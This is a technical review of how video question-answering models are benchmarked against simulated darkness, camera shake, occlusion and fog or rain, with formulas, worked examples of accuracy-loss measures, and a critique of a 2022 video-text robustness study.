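# Robustness of video question-answering models to simulated lighting, camera motion, occlusion and weather

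## What video question answering is and how a loss in accuracy is counted

Video question answering is the task of answering questions about the content of a video. A question may be about an object, an action, the order of two events or why someone did something. In most tests, the system picks from a short list of options, and its accuracy is the percentage of questions for which it picks the reference answer, which is fixed in advance. Researchers usually measure accuracy on clear, steady footage. But cameras on cars, drones, robots and people also record at night and in fog, shake as they move, and have their view blocked. Some tests therefore alter clear footage artificially and count how many correct answers become wrong. This alteration is called a perturbation, and it leaves the question and reference answer unchanged. The original video is called the clean video.

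### From video to answer

*VideoQA in the Era of LLMs* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two formats, multiple-choice and open-ended. One of its multiple-choice examples comes from NExT-QA, a dataset of daily-life clips that average 42 seconds, with five options per question. The question is what a person did after taking a black item away, and the correct option is that the person patted the animal. Open-ended answers are harder to mark. For some models, Xiao and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the free text matched the reference answer, and that judge can make mistakes. Most robustness tests use multiple choice, where marking only requires comparing the chosen letter with the correct one.

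A video-language model takes video frames and text as input and produces text. A minute of footage at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames. Software first selects a small number of them, often 16 to 64, and the model misses anything that happens only between the selected frames. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each selected frame into a series of numerical vectors called tokens. A smaller network converts these into a form that a language model can take in. The language model processes them together with the question and the options and outputs an answer.

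Developers usually choose frames by uniform sampling, which *HanDyVQA* (2025), a test about hands and the objects they handle, defines as dividing the video into *n* equal segments and taking the frame at the centre of each. Some developers instead sample at a fixed rate up to a cap. *Meta-Video* (2026) describes a version that switches to uniform sampling once the cap is reached. At one frame per second with a cap of 64, a 40-second clip yields 40 frames, while a ten-minute clip yields 64 frames spaced more than nine seconds apart.

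The number of frames a model samples affects whether a brief perturbation reaches it at all. If a model receives 16 evenly spaced frames from a 60-second clip, the first two fall at about 1.9 and 5.6 seconds. A bus that blocks the camera from second 2 to second 5.5 appears in none of the 16 frames, so the model's input is the same as if the bus had never passed. With 64 frames, four show the bus. Fog that lasts the whole clip appears in every frame at either setting. If the event needed to answer the question happens only while the bus blocks the view, the model with 16 frames misses it in the clean video too, so the bus cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

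Even on clean footage, sampling has a large effect on accuracy. *Meta-Video* reports that accuracy on Video-MME, a general video test, rose from 50.0% to 65.5% when the number of frames increased from 4 to 128. *Moment-Video* (2026), which concentrates on very brief events, found that 64 uniformly sampled frames missed 27 of 609 events. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (2025) tested several small models with the same sampling policy and found that some scores were higher than the published ones and others lower, so part of the published difference between models came from sampling.

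Sampling more frames does not make up for a perturbation that affects all of them. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models with 16 uniformly sampled frames each, then varied the number on 500 videos. Between 8 and 32 frames, the share of correct answers that stayed correct under noise, blur and heavy compression changed only modestly. A result for a brief obstruction, however, means little unless the sampling policy is reported with it. Policies can differ widely within one test. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares simulated with real bad weather, used separate settings for each model family, with a cap of 16 frames for one model and 768 for others.

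### The paired test

To measure the effect of a perturbation, researchers run the model twice on each question, once with the clean video and once with the perturbed copy. The question, options and reference answer stay the same. If the two runs also use the same frame positions and model settings, the difference in accuracy comes from the altered pixels. Comparing clear videos with a different set of foggy ones would not isolate the effect of fog, because the foggy set might have harder questions. Footage of real fog usually has this problem, because there is rarely a clear recording of the same events.

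The perturbations in such a test may be ordinary or adversarial. An ordinary perturbation imitates conditions that arise without anyone intending harm, such as dusk, a shaking camera or rain. Its designer sets the strength and look of the effect without reference to the model. Designers find an adversarial perturbation by searching for changes that cause errors, and it can be too faint for a person to notice. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a study of still images, treats adversarial perturbations as a worst-case security question and tests only distortions that arise without an attacker.

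*INFACT* includes both random and adversarial noise, and its results show why the two should not be averaged together. Yang and colleagues optimised the adversarial noise against three vision networks, one of them Qwen3-VL-8B. On questions whose answers are in the video, that model kept 78.5% of its correct answers under random noise and 67.6% under adversarial noise. InternVL3.5-8B, which was not one of the three, kept 79.2% and 79.6%. An adversarial result therefore depends on which models the attack was built against. Simulated fog is not optimised against any model, so a result for it can at least be read as an estimate for other fog of similar density, if the simulation is good.

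Total accuracy does not show how many answers changed between the clean and perturbed runs. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly on clean video and 45 on perturbed video, it may have lost 15 right answers and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 10. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes this point for still images, where mild distortion sometimes raises accuracy even as the model becomes less reliable on questions it had answered correctly. Two other figures measure these changes. Xiao and colleagues report the flip rate, the proportion of all answers that changed. Yang and colleagues report the Resist Rate, the proportion of originally right answers that stayed right. In the example, the Resist Rate is 75% in the first case and 58% in the second.

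### Four measures of the loss

Let *C* be accuracy on clean video and *P* accuracy on perturbed video, both in per cent. Let *g* be the accuracy that random guessing would give, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. The common measures are:

- absolute drop = *C* − *P*, in percentage points
- relative drop = (*C* − *P*) / *C*, in per cent
- relative robustness = 1 − (*C* − *P*) / *C*
- share of the above-chance margin lost = (*C* − *P*) / (*C* − *g*), in per cent

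The relative robustness score is one minus the relative drop. Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues use it in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations* (2023, first published in 2022) for the task of finding the right video for a caption. A score of 1 means the perturbation made no difference, and a score above 1 means the model did better on the perturbed video.

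The same loss in accuracy can be reported as three different numbers. Suppose a model answering questions with four options scores 60% on clean video and 45% on perturbed video. Its absolute drop is 15 percentage points. Its relative drop is 15/60, or 25%, and its relative robustness is 0.75. The loss can also be measured relative to chance. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's clean score was 35 points above chance, and it lost 15 of those 35 points, or 43%.

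The choice of measure can also change which model looks more robust. In the table below, model A is the one just described, and B and C are two more invented models on the same test.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Relative robustness | Above-chance margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% | 0.75 | 43% |
| B | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 20% | 0.80 | 28% |
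| C | 40% | 31% | 9 points | 22.5% | 0.775 | 60% |

Model B has the largest absolute drop, model A has the largest relative drop, and model C has lost the largest share of its margin above chance. C's drop in percentage points is small mainly because its starting margin was small.

The same thing happens with real models, though less dramatically. In the *GRAPE-Bench* results, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.0% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model and from 75.1% to 63.8% for the next size up. The larger model lost more points (11.3 against 10.4) but a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy (15.0% against 15.7%). Papers also differ in which figure they emphasize. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026), which introduced the PVRBench test, describes an 18-point fall, from 51% to 33%, as a 35% drop.

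Relative drop can understate the loss on multiple-choice tests, because a model that can make out nothing will still guess some answers right, so its accuracy tends to stop falling at the guessing level. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) observed this on still images under blur and occlusion. When asked to predict their own scores, most of the models predicted too large a fall, often to zero, but their accuracy fell only to the guessing level. Model C in the table could therefore lose all visual ability and show a relative drop of only 37.5%, while model B would show a drop of 72%. The share of the above-chance margin lost would be 100% for both, but this measure becomes unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance, because the divisor is then tiny.

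Chance accuracy can also be too low a baseline, because many questions give away part of their answer in the wording or have options that common sense can rule out. When Xiao and colleagues trained and tested models on only the questions and options, the models kept more than 70% of the accuracy of the same models with video. To account for this, Saxena and colleagues replace *g* with the model's measured accuracy when the image is missing. If model A scored 40% from the text alone, the video would add only 20 points to its clean score, and a 15-point loss would be three quarters of that gain.

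A small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a model is robust. When Xiao and colleagues shuffled the frames of videos, accuracy barely changed for most models, even on questions about the order of events. Those models were answering without the information that shuffling destroyed. Likewise, a model that makes little use of the picture will lose little accuracy when the picture is darkened.

The absolute drop is the simplest measure for practical use because it gives the number of extra wrong answers per hundred questions. Comparing models of unequal skill requires one of the measures with a floor. Readers can calculate any of the four measures if a paper reports both accuracies and the number of answer options. If it also reports a score without the video, they can make the further correction.

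### Whether the question can still be answered

All of these measures count a wrong answer against the model. This is fair only if the perturbed video still contains enough information to answer the question, a property known as answerability. If simulated fog completely hides a traffic light, no viewer could tell its colour, so a wrong answer does not measure the model's perception or reasoning.

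Missing evidence can account for much of a measured loss in accuracy. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on 100 four-option questions with clean video, and fog removes the evidence for 20 of them. If the fog had no other effect, the model would get about 48 of the remaining 80 right, plus 5 of the 20 by guessing, for a total of 53%. If its measured accuracy were 45%, missing evidence would explain 7 of the 15 lost points, and the other 8 would come from the model's errors on questions that were still answerable.

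A video may contain only some of the evidence needed to answer a question. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,721 questions about natural, unaltered videos into answerable, guessable and unanswerable. A question is guessable when the answer is not visible but something in view narrows it down. For example, finished flooring beside a scraped patch suggests what the worker will do next. Evidence was missing because it was hidden or out of frame, too small or blurred, or outside the time covered by the clip. Simulated occlusion and fog can also hide or blur evidence.

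Models seldom indicate whether a video contains enough evidence to answer the question. When asked for a brief answer, Qwen3-VL-8B declined only 10.6% of the unanswerable questions and gave a suitably hedged guess on none of the guessable ones. A multiple-choice test that requires a letter does not let a model decline, so its results cannot show whether the model misread the scene or lacked the evidence to answer.

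People can check whether a question is still answerable after a video is perturbed. Yang and colleagues drew 200 perturbed examples for each type of perturbation in *INFACT* and showed them to three annotators who did not know the reference answers. The annotators judged between 98.5% and 100% still answerable, and their majority choice on those almost always matched the reference. Deliberately misleading captions, checked separately, did somewhat worse, at 94%. This is good evidence that questions remain answerable under *INFACT*'s noise, blur and compression at the strengths used, but it does not extend to dense fog or a large obstruction, which need a separate check.

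A human score on the same perturbed videos is more informative than a yes-or-no audit because it measures the size of the unavoidable loss. If people fall from 95% to 93% where a model falls from 60% to 45%, nearly all of the model's loss is due to the model itself. If people fall to 75%, the perturbation has probably removed much of the evidence. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on visual question-answering tests and found that roughly half had no human baseline and very few described how people had viewed the material. Its own experiment, with 153 participants and 960 image questions, varied the viewing time and whether the question came before or after the image. Human accuracy shifted by as much as 24 percentage points, more than any drop in the hypothetical examples above. For video, researchers must also decide whether people may pause and replay the clip, and whether they watch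 all of it or only the 16 or 32 frames that the model received.

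## How lighting, camera motion, occlusion and weather are simulated

Whether a question can still be answered depends on how the perturbation changed the picture. Most benchmarks create perturbations by applying a formula to the pixel values in each frame of a clean video and saving the result as a new video. In the formulas below, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some formulas need only the pixel values, while others also need the distance from the camera to every object, which ordinary video does not record.

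### Lighting

Halving the light in a scene does not halve the pixel values. Cameras store brightness on a curved scale that reserves more of the available values for dark tones. Roughly, *V* = *L*^(1/2.2), where *L* is the amount of light and *V* is the stored value. A simulator that works in linear light first undoes this curve, then multiplies the light by a factor *k*, then applies the curve again:

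*V*′ = min(1, *k* · *V*^2.2)^(1/2.2)

If *V* is 0.5 and *k* is one quarter, the new value is about 0.27. A simulator that skipped the conversion and divided the stored value by four would get 0.125, which corresponds to about 5% of the original light instead of 25%. Two tests described as using a quarter of the original brightness can therefore differ fivefold in the amount of light they simulate.

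The "min" in the formula limits each pixel to the brightness of white, which is called clipping. At *k* = 4, every stored value above 0.53 becomes exactly 1, so a pale shirt and the pale wall behind it merge, and no later processing can separate them. Darkening destroys detail more gradually. At *k* = 1/100, the 256 brightness levels of ordinary video shrink to about 32, and slightly different shadow values round to the same level. Simulators often add a tone curve, a function that assigns a new brightness to each old one, for example to deepen the mid-tones while leaving black and white unchanged.

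Real dark footage is also grainy, because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies by about √*N* from one exposure to the next. That variation is 1% of the average at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The camera's electronics add an error that does not shrink as the light dims. A clip that has only been dimmed is therefore too clean, and turning the brightness back up would recover much of it. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) simulates low light by lowering the pixel values and adding both photon and electronic noise. Some tests of night scenes simulate the raw sensor values, before the camera processes them.

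Scaling changes how much light there is, but not where it comes from. A darkened afternoon keeps its daytime shadows and lacks the bright pools under lamps and the glare from headlights seen on a street at night. Moving the light requires knowing the shape of the scene. Kar and colleagues place new lamps, including a flash at the camera's position, in a three-dimensional model of the scene and compute what they would illuminate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of robot arms, uses a fully computer-generated scene, so it can change the colour and direction of the light directly and switch the shadows on or off. For recorded footage, which has no such model, the GRAPE-Bench renderer by He and colleagues adds approximate headlights and street lighting to the darkened frames.

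### Camera motion

To make a steady clip shake, software moves, turns and enlarges each frame slightly. A point at position *x*, measured from the centre of frame *t*, goes to

*x*′ = *s*ₜ · *R*(θₜ) · *x* + *u*ₜ

where *u*ₜ is the shift, *R*(θₜ) a rotation by the angle θₜ, and *s*ₜ the zoom. If the software drew these values afresh for every frame, the picture would jump about at random. A hand or a drone moves continuously, so a simulator can instead draw values for a few moments in the clip and interpolate between them.

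Even small simulated camera rotations and zooms can noticeably shift the edges of the image. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, a two-degree rotation moves a point at the left or right edge by about 22 pixels, and a 5% zoom moves it by 32. The shift also leaves empty strips at the border. If the software crops the border to remove them, it also removes anything there that was needed to answer the question.

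A flat transformation of this kind is nearly right for a camera that only turns, but wrong for one that changes position, because nearby objects then move across the picture faster than distant ones (parallax). For example, if an object one metre wide and one metre away spans 1,000 pixels, sliding the camera five centimetres sideways shifts an object one metre away by 50 pixels, one at ten metres by 5, and one at 100 metres by half a pixel. The flat transformation shifts them all by the same amount. This matters for questions about distance and layout, because parallax is one of the cues viewers use to answer them.

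Shake also causes blur, because the camera moves while the shutter is open. The blurred frame is the average of the views the camera had during the exposure:

*B* = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*ₙ) / *n*

The approximation of camera motion that takes the least compute blurs the whole frame in one direction. Fei and colleagues blur at a random angle, with a radius that rises from 5 pixels at the lowest severity to 35 at the highest. Kar and colleagues instead use depth to turn a still image into a 3D point cloud, move a virtual camera along a short path through it, and average the views. The camera's movement exposes gaps behind nearby objects, which another program fills with invented background. The resulting image has correct parallax wherever the depth is correct.

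A video's neighbouring frames are another source of views to average. GRAPE-Bench averages them when simulating camera shake, so objects that were already moving also leave trails. At 30 frames per second, the shutter can stay open for at most a thirtieth of a second, but three neighbouring frames span a fifteenth. Averaging them without interpolation can therefore produce trails that are too long, or separate ghost images instead of a smooth smear. In *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimate how each region moves between frames and blur the faster regions more. Their benchmark, MLVP, tests whether a model can match videos to captions, but its perturbations would work equally well for testing question answering.

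### Occlusion

An obstruction is a second layer that covers part of the frame. If *M* is the colour of the layer and α its opacity at a given pixel, the new value is

*I*′ = (1 − α) · *I* + α · *M*

The layer hides the scene completely at α = 1. At α = 0.6 it is translucent, like a greasy smear or dirty glass, and 40% of the original contrast remains.

The opacity map may stay fixed or move from frame to frame. Dirt on the lens covers the same part of every frame, so an object hidden behind it can reappear when the camera pans. A passing pedestrian blocks the scene only briefly. PVRBench, He and colleagues' benchmark of perturbed navigation and spatial videos, includes one effect of each kind, labeled "static" and "dynamic".

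The choice of what to cover has a larger effect than the formula. A randomly placed patch may hide only sky. Zhang and colleagues cover the most important object instead. A video-language model captions the clip, a detection model searches the frames for the caption's key nouns, and the software places an occluder over the main object and tracks it. This makes the test harder, but questions about the covered object may no longer be answerable.

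Both methods cover part of the scene with something that was never in it. Kar and colleagues instead produce occlusion by moving the viewpoint until one object in the room hides another, such as a plant in front of a fridge. The occlusion then has a plausible cause and outline. Their method requires a full three-dimensional model of the scene with labelled objects, which almost no existing video has.

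Water on the lens works differently from dirt, because each drop bends light. The usual simulation moves pixels instead of covering them:

*I*′(*x*) = *I*(*x* + δ(*x*))

Here δ(*x*) is a displacement that is zero outside the drops and large inside them. Every colour inside a drop comes from somewhere else in the same frame. The average brightness hardly changes, but a road sign behind a drop becomes unreadable. In GRAPE-Bench the drops stay in place for the whole clip, as drops on glass would for a short time.

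### Weather

Fog can be written as a layer whose opacity grows with distance. Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model, which for evenly spread fog is

*I* = *J* · exp(−β*d*) + *A* · (1 − exp(−β*d*))

*J* is the clear pixel, *d* is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. The first term is the light from the object that gets through the fog. The second is the daylight that the fog scatters towards the camera, where *A* is the colour of fog that extends infinitely far.

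In pale fog with *A* = 0.8 and β = 0.03 per metre, a dark car with *J* = 0.2 looks lighter the farther away it is. At 10 metres, exp(−0.3) or 74% of the car's light reaches the camera, and the pixel becomes 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26, or about 0.36. At 100 metres only 5% does, and the pixel becomes about 0.77, almost the colour of the fog. A light car with *J* = 0.7 differs from the dark one by 0.5 in clear air, by 0.37 at 10 metres in the fog, and by 0.025 at 100 metres. That last difference is about six of the 256 levels in ordinary video. Distant objects therefore vanish first, so a question about the car in front may stay easy when a question about the next junction has become impossible.

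The formula needs *d* for every pixel. When a dataset has no recorded depth, Kar and colleagues use MiDaS, a neural network that estimates it from a single image. Errors in the estimate make the simulated fog too thin or too thick. If a cyclist is 50 metres away and the network estimates 25, the fog lets through 47% of the light from the cyclist instead of 22%. In video, stationary objects will also fade in and out if the estimate varies from frame to frame.

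Many simulations ignore depth. They blend a cloud-like random texture over the frame, so a nearby pedestrian may look as faint as the hills behind him. GRAPE-Bench uses smoothly drifting layers of haze with reduced contrast. He et al., who introduced PVRBench, write all their perturbations as one multiplication of the frame by a mask with values between 0 and 1. This multiplication can only darken a pixel, so it cannot by itself turn a dark car pale.

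For rain and snow, a renderer draws many small particles, usually in several layers at different distances. Each particle leaves a streak as long as the distance it travels during the exposure. In an exposure of a sixtieth of a second, a raindrop falling at six metres per second leaves a ten-centimetre streak, which the lens from the parallax example records as 50 pixels at two metres and 5 at 20. A snowflake falling at one metre per second leaves a streak of only 8 pixels at two metres, so it looks like a blob. Beyond some distance the particles are too small to draw one by one, and the renderer replaces them with haze. GRAPE-Bench follows this scheme and also approximates reflections on a wet road, but its snow never settles on the ground.

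Adding geometry to a simulation does not take much computing time. On one graphics processor, Kar and colleagues' depth-based defocus took 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images, against 0.54 seconds for plain blur. They also found that the weaknesses their method exposed correlated well with those exposed by computationally intensive photorealistic rendering. That finding compares two kinds of simulation, on tasks such as estimating surface orientation, so it does not show that the method matches real fog.

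### From still images to video

Most of these tests derive from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for programs that name the object in a photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it by applying 15 types of perturbation, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. The fog is a random cloud-like texture generated with the diamond-square algorithm, without accounting for depth.

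The design also separated robustness from general accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich expressed each network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network whose score they set at 100. The newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on perturbed images, a clear improvement. But when they counted only the increase in errors from clean to perturbed images, ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Nearly all of its advantage on perturbed images came from its higher accuracy on clean ones.

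*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. These gaps matter for video. Hendrycks and Dietterich included translation, rotation and tilt in a companion set, ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In most of these sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before. ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as the image was gradually rescaled. However, each sequence still shows a frozen scene, so it contains no events to ask questions about.

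Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to real video in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*. They kept the five severities and applied 12 types of perturbation to short clips from two datasets, to test models that name the action shown. Seven types arise during filming: shot noise, motion blur, fog, rain, and changes in contrast, brightness and saturation. The other five arise when software compresses and transmits the video: two forms of H.265 compression, bit errors, lost packets and a changed frame rate.

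Transmission errors have no real equivalent in still images. A video codec stores many frames as differences from other frames, so damage to one frame spreads to those that depend on it. Blocks of wrong colour then smear across the picture until a complete frame arrives. Yi and colleagues simulate these errors by damaging the encoded data and then decoding it, which produces the artefacts. GRAPE-Bench later adopted the same approach.

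The new types were milder than the weather at the settings Yi and colleagues chose. TimeSformer, the most robust of the models they compared on clips from the Kinetics dataset, had 82.2% accuracy on clean video. Averaged over the five severities, its accuracy was 71.5% with bit errors, 75.4% with lost packets and 55.3% with fog. The ranking depends on the settings, because level three of fog isn't calibrated to match level three of packet loss. Kar and colleagues tried to put severities on a common scale by adjusting each effect until its score on a standard measure of image similarity matched that of the corresponding ImageNet-C level. Effects matched this way change the picture by the same amount on that measure, but they can still remove very different amounts of evidence.

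### Temporal coherence

Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a separate fog cloud for each image, which works for unrelated photographs. Doing the same for each frame of a video would change the fog's shape 30 times a second, whereas real fog drifts and a real obstruction stays put or moves along a path. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of the earlier video test by Schiappa and colleagues, which mostly applied image effects frame by frame.

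Simulated changes can make a test too easy if they are independent from frame to frame. Suppose patches cover a random 30% of each frame and a model receives 16 frames of a parked car. The chance that a given spot on the car is covered in all 16 is 0.3^16, or about four in a billion, so the model can piece the car together from several frames. A fixed obstruction of the same size hides the same 30% throughout. Similarly, averaging 16 frames reduces independent noise to a quarter but does not reduce a pattern that is identical in every frame.

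Changing each frame independently can also make a test artificially hard. Flickering fog adds false movement that may lead a model to report an event that didn't happen. The test can therefore overstate or understate a model's robustness, and the only way to measure the error is to run the same model with the effect applied coherently and then incoherently across frames.

A good simulation gives each effect its own behaviour over time, with new noise in every frame, fixed dirt, drifting fog and falling rain. Zhang and colleagues instead repeat one pattern in every frame for their low-level effects, which include noise, fog and snow. This suits thin, still fog. But photon noise is independent from one frame to the next, so a repeated pattern looks more like dust on the sensor, and repeated snow would hang motionless in the air.

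How much a simulation's coherence across frames affects the model's input depends on the sampling rate. At one frame per second, a raindrop has left the picture by the next sampled frame, and a hand that shakes several times a second has moved to an unrelated position. Simulating rain or camera shake coherently then looks much like simulating it separately for each frame, apart from the streaks and blur within each frame. Coherence matters most for slow or lasting effects such as fog, dirt and a parked van in the foreground.

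### Generative editing

A newer approach uses a generative model to remake the whole video from a description, whereas the methods above leave the events in the clip unchanged. For *RO-Bench*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the captions of source videos, changing the object, its action, the background or the visual style. Text-driven video editors then produced clips to match the new captions, and people filtered out the poor ones. The benchmark has about 2,100 videos with 8,600 multiple-choice questions. Across eight models, mean accuracy was 70.3% on the original videos and 52.7% on the edited ones. Accuracy fell most on questions about actions, by 24 points, and fell by 11.5 points on questions about whether an object was present.

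In principle, a generative editor could add effects that procedural weather cannot, such as snow on the roofs and slush on the road. But it gives researchers less control. With procedural fog, a researcher can double β and every object in the clip stays where it was. A generative editor may change a hand or remove a bystander while altering the background.

For the same reason, *RO-Bench* does not fit the definition of a perturbation used so far. Its edits are meant to change the content, and the correct options come from the captions, so the right answer can change with the video. The 17.6-point drop may reflect unfamiliar scenes, harder questions or clips that do not quite match their captions. Manual filtering reduces these mismatches, but the result is not comparable with a drop under fog with the question and answer unchanged.

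### How the benchmarks sort their perturbations

The four families used here follow PVRBench. Other benchmarks use different groupings, and the differences are clearest for motion blur. Kar and colleagues treat it as camera motion because that is its cause. Hendrycks and Dietterich group it with defocus because the images look similar, as do Saxena and colleagues, who also include zoom and frosted-glass blur. Fei and colleagues reserve their camera category for new viewpoints and count motion blur, along with fog, as sensor noise.

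A wet lens is also hard to classify, because rain causes it but its effect on the picture is closer to that of an obstruction. In ImageNet-C, an extra corruption type called spatter, which covers rain or mud on the lens, is classed as weather. PVRBench counts lens obstructions as occlusion, and GRAPE-Bench has a separate group for lens and glass. Yi and colleagues sort perturbations by time as well as by stage. They call a perturbation temporal if the software needs several frames to make it, and spatial if it needs only one. Fog and rain are therefore spatial in their scheme, although in reality both develop over time.

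| Benchmark | Motion blur | Fog | Wet, dirty or covered lens | Dark or bright footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich | Blur | Weather | Weather (frost, spatter) | Weather (brightness) |
| Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C, Yi and colleagues | Acquisition, temporal | Acquisition, spatial | None | Acquisition, spatial |
| 3D Common Corruptions, Kar and colleagues | Camera motion | Weather | None; objects that hide others are under semantics | Lighting; low-light noise is under noise |
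| LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues | Sensor noise | Sensor noise | Sensor noise (textured glass) | Light conditions |
| MLVP, Zhang and colleagues | Mid-level | Low-level | None; a covered main object is mid-level | None |
| PVRBench, He and colleagues | No separate type | Weather | Occlusion | Lighting |
| GRAPE-Bench, He and colleagues | Blur | Weather | Lens and glass | Exposure; night is grouped with the driving weather |

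These choices affect any average taken over a category. In Yi and colleagues' results, TimeSformer lost 26.9 points in fog, 11.7 in rain and 6.1 when the brightness changed. Its mean loss for weather is 19.3 points if the category includes only fog and rain, but 14.9 if it also includes brightness, as in ImageNet-C. Comparisons between benchmarks are safer for single effects than for categories, and safer still when the papers state the formula and its settings.

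## The 2022 study of perturbed video and text, and a 2026 successor

Early tests of perturbed video and language focused on retrieval rather than question answering. In text-to-video retrieval, a model ranks clips by how well they match a written description. Schiappa and colleagues made this the main task of their 2022 study, which they called the first extensive one of its kind. They reported a smaller experiment on question answering in an appendix.

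### MSRVTT-P and YouCook2-P

The study produced two benchmarks from existing datasets. MSRVTT-P uses 1,000 short clips of varied activities, each with one caption. YouCook2-P uses 3,305 clips cut from 457 long cooking videos, so many of its clips look alike. The study applies 18 types of visual perturbation at five severities, or 90 in all. It also applies 35 text perturbations, including typing errors, swapped synonyms, deleted nouns and switched genders. Only 31 of these apply to YouCook2 because its captions never mention gender.

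The five models, MIL-NCE, VideoCLIP, UniVL, COOT and FIT, have between 8 million and 181 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Each converts videos and texts into vectors, and a shorter distance between two vectors means a better match. Some had only pre-training on a large general collection (zero-shot). Others had further training on the target dataset (fine-tuning) or trained only on that dataset (from scratch). A retrieval counted as correct if the right clip was among the top five.

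The table gives relative robustness on MSRVTT-P, where 1 means no loss. MIL-NCE is zero-shot and the other three are fine-tuned.

| Group | What the software does | FIT | UniVL | VideoCLIP | MIL-NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Motion, zoom and defocus blur | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Camera | Fixed rotation, random rotation, random shift | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Digital | JPEG and two kinds of MPEG compression | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
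| Noise | Gaussian, impulse, shot and speckle noise | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Temporal | Slowing, reversing, shuffling or freezing frames | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

FIT kept about three quarters of its performance under noise, while three other models kept about a quarter. Schiappa and colleagues suggest that FIT's vision transformer, a newer type of network, is more robust than the convolutional networks the others use. But FIT also learned from different data and looks at only four frames per clip. UniVL, VideoCLIP and COOT all use MIL-NCE's visual encoder, so the study compared five models but only two visual encoders. The three low noise scores are therefore close to a single result.

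None of the 18 perturbation types covers part of the view or adds fog, rain or snow. Gaussian noise was meant to represent low light, but the software did not darken the picture. The camera group comes closest to the conditions this report covers, but it uses a new random angle or position for every frame, so the picture jumps instead of swaying. The appendix lists the same method and settings for shot noise and impulse noise, so either two of the four noise types were identical or the description contains an error.

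### The three findings

The first finding was that perturbed video usually hurt performance more than perturbed text. On MSRVTT-P, all nine model versions kept more of their performance when the text changed in realistic ways than when the video did. Fine-tuned VideoCLIP scored 0.89 for text and 0.66 for video, while fine-tuned FIT, which uses a different encoder, scored 0.88 and 0.86. These text scores exclude changes that delete or reorder words. Including them lowers FIT's text score to 0.77, below its video score. The finding therefore depends on which perturbations go into each average, and there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a typing error with that of blur.

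Pre-trained models were also slightly more robust than models trained from scratch. On perturbed MSRVTT-P videos, FIT scored 0.91 zero-shot, 0.86 after fine-tuning and 0.84 from scratch, while VideoCLIP scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.63. On YouCook2-P, however, VideoCLIP scored slightly lower zero-shot (0.50) than when trained from scratch (0.53). The study tested only these two models in all three versions. Current video-language models start from pre-trained networks, so they have no from-scratch version to compare.

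The third finding was that models relied on scenes and objects more than on motion. Shuffling or reversing the frames of a clip barely changed the results. Negating a caption, switching its genders or scrambling its word order also had little effect, while replacing a noun lowered performance noticeably more. The one exception was that every model did badly when whole segments of the long cooking videos were rearranged. But that change puts different footage at the times the caption refers to, so the clip may no longer show the step described.

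The data may explain part of this result. If only one clip in 1,000 shows a little girl doing gymnastics, a model can find it from a single frame. The experiment shows that these models did not need motion to do well at this task, but they may still be able to use it.

Later work on larger models is relevant mainly to this third finding. Xiao and colleagues found much the same in question answering in 2024, in the shuffling experiment described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also cite TemRobBench, a 2025 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, as evidence that large multimodal models often ignore motion. The closest later evidence on the first finding is from Zhang and colleagues' own retrieval tests, which used smaller models than those now used for video question answering.

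### The question-answering experiment

Schiappa and colleagues tested only VideoCLIP on MSRVTT-QA, a multiple-choice test on the same kind of clips. VideoCLIP cannot write an answer, so it compares the video with each option and picks the closest match. This makes the task similar to finding the right caption for a video. The table shows the model's relative robustness on this task and in retrieval.

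| Group | Retrieval: scratch | Retrieval: zero-shot | Retrieval: fine-tuned | Questions: scratch | Questions: zero-shot | Questions: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Camera | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Digital | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Noise | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
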